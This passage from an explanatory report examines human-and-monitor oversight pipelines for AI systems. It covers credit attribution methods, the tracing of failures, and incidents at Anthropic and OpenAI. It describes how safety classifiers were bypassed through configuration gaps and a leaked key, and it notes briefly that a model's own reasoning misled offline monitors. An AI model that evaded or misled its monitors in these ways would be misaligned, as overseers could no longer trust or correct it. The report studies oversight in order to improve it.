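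That last result depends heavily on the assumed alternatives. Acting on every flag has a value of −199, so a sensible organisation with no reviewer would do something else. It could act only on the 300 highest-scoring flags, which would catch 60 harmful transcripts but also lead to 240 wrongful actions, or it could switch the system off.

| Without a reviewer | Without a monitor | Monitor's credit | Reviewer's credit |
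|---|---|---|---|
| Act on all 1,079 flags | Review at random | 198 | 352 |
| Act on the top 300 flags | Review at random | 478 | 72 |
| Do nothing | Do nothing | 275 | 275 |

The pipeline is the same in all three rows. Anyone who reports a Shapley value should therefore state what they assumed would replace the missing part, and that assumption should match what the organisation would really do.

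The formula can also divide the 40 misses, with a perfect monitor and a perfect reviewer as the alternatives. Each one's share is the average of its first-failure counts in the two possible orders. The monitor gets ½ × (20 + 5) = 12.5 misses and the reviewer gets ½ × (20 + 35) = 27.5. The formula assigns half of the 15 transcripts that both would miss to each, so the division doesn't depend on order.

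Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, applied the Shapley value to simulated sepsis treatment, in which an AI recommended treatments and a clinician could override them. They examined 8,728 single-decision changes, each of which would very probably have saved a patient, and measured how much of the benefit came through the later decisions of the AI and the clinician. When they measured the two effects separately, the effects did not add up to the joint effect, with gaps of up to 95%, but the Shapley shares did. The clinician's share fell to zero when the clinician accepted everything the AI recommended, so a small share can indicate passive oversight.

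### Shapley credit as an incentive

A fair division of credit can still encourage bad choices. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that when one member can choose how the group produces its result, the fairness conditions can give that member the most credit for the least valuable option. Their proof assumes that adding a member never lowers the total, which isn't true of the running example, but the same conflict arises there.

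A bonus based on Shapley values can pay the team that builds the monitor to make the pipeline worse. Suppose the team raises the threshold so that the monitor flags only the 300 highest-scoring transcripts. With the reviewer, the pipeline now makes 45 catches and 12 wrongful actions, so its value falls from 550 to 438. But the monitor alone is now worth 360, and if the reviewer would read 300 transcripts at random without the monitor, the monitor's credit rises from 198 to about 405.

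Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that no rule for dividing blame can always do all four of the following: assign all of the blame, treat equal contributors equally, spare those who contributed nothing, and avoid blaming someone more for performing better. In one of their simulations, an agent could override another's moves but incurred a penalty for doing so, and its Shapley blame was not lowest when it acted optimally.

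Blaming each agent for the improvement it could have made alone passed that test but had other faults. In a simulation with four agents, the blame added up to more than the total loss when any one agent could have fixed the problem. When two agents had to change together, no agent received any blame. Likewise, neither the monitor nor the reviewer would be blamed for the 15 transcripts that both would miss, since improving only one of the two would not help.

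### Trusting the monitor too much or in the wrong cases

All these rules treat the reviewer as a pair of error rates, so they can't explain why a reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict makes mistakes. Researchers often call it over-reliance when a person accepts a wrong recommendation, even if following the AI was reasonable. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

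The method requires the verdict the person reached before seeing the AI's. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. Suppose a reviewer and a monitor disagree on 200 transcripts. In 100 of them, the evidence favours the monitor's verdict, and the monitor is right 90 times. In the other 100, the evidence favours the reviewer's verdict, and the monitor is right only 30 times. The reviewer follows the monitor in 80 of the first group and 60 of the second, so the reliance level is 70%.

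| Way of deciding | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the monitor, the better of the two overall (baseline) | 120 |
| What the reviewer did | 120 |
| Follow the monitor 70% of the time, in the best cases for it | 144 |
| Follow whichever verdict the evidence favours (benchmark) | 160 |

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline, 40 decisions, is the most that combining the two verdicts could add. Guo and colleagues divide the reviewer's shortfall by this gap:

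reliance loss = (160 − 144) ÷ 40 = 40%

discrimination loss = (144 − 120) ÷ 40 = 60%

Reliance loss comes from following the monitor too often or too rarely. Here the ideal reliance level is 50%, so the reviewer follows the monitor too often. Discrimination loss comes from following the monitor in the wrong cases, and telling the reviewer to trust it less would not fix that. The reviewer needs better evidence about each case, or training in which cases the monitor gets wrong. The curve V(x) from the fact-checking experiment could show at which levels of the monitor's confidence these mistakes occur.

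Separating over-reliance from poor discrimination changed the explanation of a 2021 experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, had suggested that explanations failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it too much, but found that this reduced performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from poor discrimination, meaning that people had trouble telling when to follow the AI. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little by consulting them, so training would not have made them useful reviewers.

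The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different text. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats the best choice in each case as knowable, which may exaggerate discrimination loss, but they report that their conclusions held with a more cautious estimate. The method also covers only the cases a person judges, so it can't measure the effect of the 20 harmful transcripts that a gatekeeper keeps out of the queue.

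### What each verdict adds to the other

An organisation choosing a monitor needs to know what it would tell reviewers that they wouldn't already have worked out. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define this as

complementary value = best result from both sources − best result from the existing source alone

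"Best" means the result a rational decision-maker would get if they knew how each source relates to the truth. The calculation can measure either what the AI adds to the person or what the person adds to the AI.

In the running example, where one catch offsets ten wrongful actions, the best response to the monitor's flags alone is to do nothing, which has a value of 0. The same is true of the reviewer's verdicts alone, because a reviewer who judged all 100,000 transcripts would wrongly confirm about 5,000. Together, the monitor and reviewer are worth 550, so each has a complementary value of 550, and adding these would count the whole benefit twice. Complementary value shows what the organisation would lose without one of them, but it is unsuitable for dividing credit between them.

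Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one also used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants. Its complementary value was 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the other model. It reduced people's average error by 6.2 points, while the other model reduced it by 6.0. When the researchers highlighted the features that gave the model information people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. Complementary value identified the more helpful model, but people needed the highlighting to benefit much from the difference. The researchers had built the difference into the models, so the experiment doesn't show how often real monitors differ this much.

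People can also lose information that the AI has given them. In data on detecting deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements about 15%. The decisions people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%.

### How much the reviewer determines the outcome

An organisation may also want to know whether its reviewers influence decisions at all. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty in the outcome that the automation's output does not explain:

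responsibility = H(outcome | automation) ÷ H(outcome)

H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. H(outcome | automation) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's output is known. The measure is 0 if the automation's output determines the outcome, and 1 if the two are unrelated.

In the running example, the outcome is whether the organisation acts on a transcript. It acts on about 110 of 100,000, which gives an entropy of 0.0124 bits per transcript. Knowing whether the monitor flagged the transcript reduces this to 0.0051 bits. The reviewer's responsibility is the second figure divided by the first, or about 41%.

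The calculation doesn't account for whether each transcript was actually harmful. A reviewer who confirmed 110 of the flags at random would also score 41%, although only about eight of those transcripts would be harmful. A reviewer who confirmed every flag would score 0%, even if every flag were correct. The measure can help detect rubber-stamping, but a higher score doesn't mean the reviewer's decisions were more accurate.

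A person can have a high responsibility score and still make the combined result worse than the classifier's alone. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes an experiment in which 60 students sorted rectangles by length, as if checking for factory defects, with advice from an automated classifier. Some students had a d′ of 1 and a classifier with a d′ of 2.3. Their ideal responsibility was 12%, but they took on 46%. Their combined d′ was only 2.0, so they would have done better by always following the classifier.

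Human responsibility also falls as automation improves. In Douer and Meyer's model, a person who uses advice perfectly has less than 20% responsibility once the automation's d′ is more than twice their own. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop doesn't guarantee meaningful human control. A person may still bear full legal responsibility for an outcome they barely influenced.

These scores are averages over many cases and assume that the person and the automation don't change over time. For single past events, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures. One measures how much the person contributed to the information behind the decision, and the other measures how reasonable the person's action was.

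### Matching the rule to the decision

| Rule | What it compares the pipeline with | How it treats interaction | Decision it can guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | Every stage succeeding | Assigns shared misses to the earlier stage | Which missed cases each team should study |
| Logarithmic split | Every stage catching everything | Assumes each hit rate stays fixed | Which stage to investigate first |
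| Marginal improvement | The same pipeline with one change | Includes it only if the changed pipeline is tested as a whole | Whether to retrain reviewers, change the monitor or add capacity |
| Shapley value | The pipeline without one or both parts | Splits it evenly | How to share a cost or reward |
| Reliance and discrimination losses | The best choice between two verdicts | Measures how well the reviewer uses the monitor | What to teach reviewers |
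| Complementary value | The best use of one source alone | Counts it in full for each source | Which monitor to buy, or what evidence to show |
| Douer and Meyer's measure | An outcome that the monitor fully determines | Measures influence, regardless of accuracy | Whether reviewers are rubber-stamping |

A shortage of reviewers can distort several of these rules. When the budget in the running example fell to 300 reviews, the monitor flagged 60 harmful transcripts and the reviewer confirmed 45. Counting first failures would assign 40 misses to the monitor and 15 to the reviewer. The monitor's share of the logarithmic loss would rise from 44% to 64%, although it ranks transcripts as well as before. Treating the capacity loss as a separate stage corrects this, with 28% of the loss assigned to the monitor, 36% to the shortage of reviews and 36% to the reviewer.

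The organisation can compare the options directly by their marginal improvement. From that starting point, raising the monitor's hit rate by ten points would add about 7.5 catches, if reviewers recognised the new cases as often as the old ones. Raising the reviewers' hit rate by ten points would add about 6, and restoring the other 779 reviews would add 15. The organisation can then divide each option's cost by its extra catches and subtract any false confirmations it would bring.

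## Tracing a real failure to a stage

The formulas in the previous section divide many misses between stages. After a serious incident, an organisation has only one case and needs to know where the pipeline failed. An investigator can follow that case through the same steps as a planted one, but has to reconstruct each step from whatever the organisation recorded.

| Question | Evidence | What a "no" suggests |
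|---|---|---|
| Did the monitor examine the activity? | Logs of the monitor running on that traffic | A gap in coverage |
| Did the monitor flag it? | The score, and the threshold in force that day | A weak monitor, or a threshold raised to save reviews |
| Did the flag reach a person? | Filter and queue records | A filter's mistake, or too few reviewers |
| Did that person see the evidence and judge it harmful? | A copy of the screen, the time spent, the verdict and the reasons | Missing evidence, or a reviewer's error |
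| Did the rules allow action? | The written rule, and who could approve action | A rule set too high, or too little authority |

The investigator needs the versions of the monitor, filters and rules that were in use when the failure happened. Companies change them often, so today's monitor may flag a transcript that the old one let through. The reviewer's reasons should come from notes written at the time, because people who know how a case ended find it hard to recall how it looked to them beforehand.

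The investigation should continue past the first failure, because the reviewer might also have missed the case, as with 15 of the 20 harmful transcripts that the monitor misses in the running example.

### Replaying the case with one change

To find out whether a stage caused the failure, the investigator changes only that stage and runs the case again. This is easy for automated stages. A monitor built on a language model may give different answers on different runs, so the investigator should rerun it many times and report how often it flags the case.

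Anthropic ran this kind of replay on its 2026 cybersecurity incidents and discovered the weakness described earlier, in which a model's own reasoning misled the offline monitors.

Because the original reviewer now knows what happened, the investigator can give the case to other reviewers who haven't heard of the incident, mixed in with ordinary cases and with the same display and time limit. If eight out of ten of these reviewers recognise the harm, the original reviewer probably had a lapse, but if only one does, replacing the original reviewer would have changed little. Ten reviewers give only a rough answer, since eight out of ten is compatible with a true share of reviewers who would recognise the harm anywhere from 44% to 97%.

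A replay is less informative about a stage that acts while the AI is still running. It can show that a classifier would have blocked the tenth message of a conversation, but not how the conversation would have ended. The user might have given up or tried different wording after the block, and the recorded eleventh message might never have been sent.

### How much one incident can show

One incident shows where a pipeline failed, but usually not how often it fails there. A reviewer who dismisses one harmful transcript in a hundred can cause the same incident as a reviewer who dismisses half of them. To tell them apart, the organisation needs to know how often each reviewer judges similar cases correctly, which it can measure with planted cases.

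Tracing a single failure still gives some evidence about which stage is weak. The first section compared two pipelines that each catch 54 of 100 harmful cases. The reviewer is responsible for 36 of the 46 misses in the pipeline with the weak reviewer, but only 6 of the 46 in the pipeline with the strong one. If an organisation thought it equally likely to have either pipeline, tracing one randomly chosen miss to the reviewer would raise the probability of a weak reviewer from 50% to 86%. But the misses that come to light are not a random sample, because they tend to be the ones that did visible damage or that outsiders noticed.

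The kind of cause also affects how much an investigator can infer about other cases from one failure. A lapse of attention might happen once a year or once an hour, and a single instance doesn't show which. But a classifier that is switched off fails on every case it should have seen, and a rule that forbids action in one case forbids it in all similar cases. An investigator who finds either of these last two causes can infer much more, provided the same setting or rule applied to the other cases.

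### Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic

For eleven months, Anthropic's contractors used its models without biological-weapons classifiers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that caused the failure was meant only for internal use. It also stopped the logging of flags, so no reviewer would have learned of a dangerous request.

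The answer to the first question in the procedure is therefore no, at least for any monitoring that could have led to action. With the same setting, a more accurate classifier would have blocked nothing, and a more careful reviewer would have had nothing to read. Counting the gap as a miss by either would lead the company to fix the wrong thing. The failure was in the configuration, which nobody checked. Anthropic had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report.

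Companies usually test such classifiers by trying to get forbidden answers past them. The blogger thezvi argues that if someone did evade Anthropic's classifiers, there is a good chance they went around them through a gap like this one. A classifier can catch most attempts in tests and still offer no protection on traffic it doesn't control.

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message that people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that the company can fix it. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

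This is good evidence against widespread, blatant misuse, but weaker evidence about someone who took care to look legitimate. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teaming transcripts are therefore a natural place for such a person to hide misuse, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 that the scan flagged. Even if staff always recognise misuse, finding none in those 30 is consistent with up to about 34 cases among the 378. The scan may also have missed some misuse, which the staff check could not detect because it covered only flagged transcripts.

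The scan also used a different model from the original pipeline and included conversations that a blocking classifier might have cut short. So it estimates what was in the traffic, not how much of it the classifiers would have stopped.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Thezvi disputes a similar argument made elsewhere in the risk report, pointing out that someone stuck on a single step might need only one conversation to get past it. That objection makes the content of the conversations more important than their length, though it doesn't show that anyone got such help.

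The same platforms had another gap. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its own monitoring had not flagged it.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

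At OpenAI, a monitor flagged a dangerous account and people reviewed it, so the dispute is about the reviewers' decision. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that systems scanning for misuse had detected her ChatGPT account in June 2025, and that OpenAI had banned it without referring her to the police. The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

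The fullest official description of the case is a letter to Canada's AI minister from O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy. After the automated system detected the account, staff had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the case to the police. They banned the account, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral.

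The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, adds that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police and that management decided against it. It quotes a spokesperson who described the threshold as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The difference between the two descriptions of the threshold could matter, because someone can pose a risk without discussing any plans. Neither statement makes clear which wording staff were applying in June 2025.

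Three explanations would fit a decision not to refer the account:

| Explanation | What failed | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff applied the rule correctly | The rule, which was too strict for this case | Conversations that did not meet the rule as written |
| Staff misjudged the conversations or misread the rule | The reviewers' judgement | Conversations that clearly met the rule |
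| Investigators wanted a referral and someone senior refused | The reviewers' authority | The recommendation, and the reasons for refusing it |

O'Leary's explanation is consistent with a rule that was too strict. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack in a conversation. She wrote that the company would refer the user's account under the new criteria if it were discovered today.

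This amounts to a replay with a different rule, and it is the best public evidence that the old rule mattered. But OpenAI changed more than the rule, since mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. OpenAI also judged the case knowing how it had ended. A better test would have two groups of reviewers assess accounts similar to this one without knowing the outcomes, with one group using the old criteria and the other using the new ones.

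Survivors and victims' families give a different account in their lawsuits, Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the police. Complaints filed in September allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team had taken part in the decision, and denied that public relations considerations influenced it.

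These are unproven allegations. Even if investigators did recommend a referral, the case may not have met the threshold. A threat can be credible without being imminent, so the investigators may have been asking managers to go beyond the rule. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for the failure to alert the police, but his apology doesn't show which explanation is right.

Judging whether the threshold was too high in general requires knowing how many accounts fell just short of it and how many of their owners became violent. A lower threshold would lead to police referrals for more people who would never have hurt anyone, and O'Leary's letter stresses the need to protect users' privacy. The published evidence also doesn't show whether a referral eight months before the shooting would have prevented it.

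The shooter also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public, even though it has a system for spotting banned users who return. That was a failure of automated detection, regardless of how reviewers handled the first account. O'Leary doesn't say whether the system that looks for violent content had examined or flagged the second account's conversations, so the failure can't be traced further.

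More evidence may emerge from the legal disputes over OpenAI's records. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI went to court to contest the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents. McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that in November the company asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports a ruling against the company on the logs. The logs could help outsiders judge whether the conversations met the threshold, but they would need the company's internal notes to learn whether anyone overruled the investigators.

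### Cause and blame

Finding the stage that failed doesn't settle who deserves blame. A reviewer who dismisses a correct flag after ten seconds helped cause the miss. But if a manager set a quota that allowed only ten seconds per transcript, the manager may deserve more of the blame despite never having seen the case. Numerical shares of causal credit can't settle who deserves blame either, because blame also depends on what each person could reasonably have known and done.

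The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the human closest to an automated system for failures that person could barely influence. She compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

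One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators put much of the blame on the operators, although a light on the control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed. Another is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise.

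An oversight pipeline can easily produce the same pattern, because the log shows which reviewer dismissed each flag, but it is much harder to find out from it which engineer designed the summary or chose the threshold. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

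The reply to Elish is that someone who takes a job as a reviewer accepts a duty to read carefully, and to tell the organisation when the workload makes that impossible. Having little influence over the whole system doesn't excuse a reviewer for ignoring a clear case that they had the time and authority to act on. Reviewers would also have less reason to take care if they could never be at fault.

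This reply is right about individual lapses, but it doesn't refute Elish, who objects only to blame that exceeds a person's control. The reply also implies that the organisation has duties. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate, so someone has to assign the role, train the person and provide the resources. An organisation that does none of this has a weak claim that its reviewers failed in their duty.

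### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act follows a similar logic by starting with the design of the system. Companies that develop high-risk AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
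- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

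The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is sensible, but awareness may not be enough. In the Danish experiment described earlier, telling physicians that the AI had already used the test result barely changed how they combined that result with the AI's output. Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate for overseers, so a company could document its training thoroughly without knowing whether its reviewers catch anything.

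These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 will cover a company's monitoring of its own chatbots or coding agents only if their use makes them high-risk systems.

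### Evidence of time, information and authority

Before blaming a reviewer, an investigator should establish that the reviewer had a real chance to prevent the harm. To check whether the reviewer had enough time, the investigator can look up when the reviewer opened and closed the case, how many other cases were waiting, and what quota applied. The investigator can then compare the time spent with how long reviewers take on similar cases they judge correctly. If those cases take ten minutes and the quota allowed three minutes, a different reviewer would have had the same problem.

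The investigator needs a copy of what the reviewer saw on the screen, because the full transcript may contain evidence that a summary left out. One group of new reviewers can then judge the case from the original screen and another from the full transcript. If only the second group recognises the harm, the summary is the more likely cause. But the original reviewer would still be partly responsible if they could have opened the transcript with one click and had enough time to read it.

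Past decisions are better evidence of reviewers' authority than a written policy, since a reviewer may have a formal right to escalate that nobody expects them to use. If managers approved 38 of the 40 referrals that reviewers recommended in a year, the reviewers had considerable influence, but if managers approved only two, the managers were making the decisions. The investigator should also read the refusals, because managers may have had good reasons for them. Very few recommendations can also be a warning sign, if reviewers have stopped making them because they expect a refusal.
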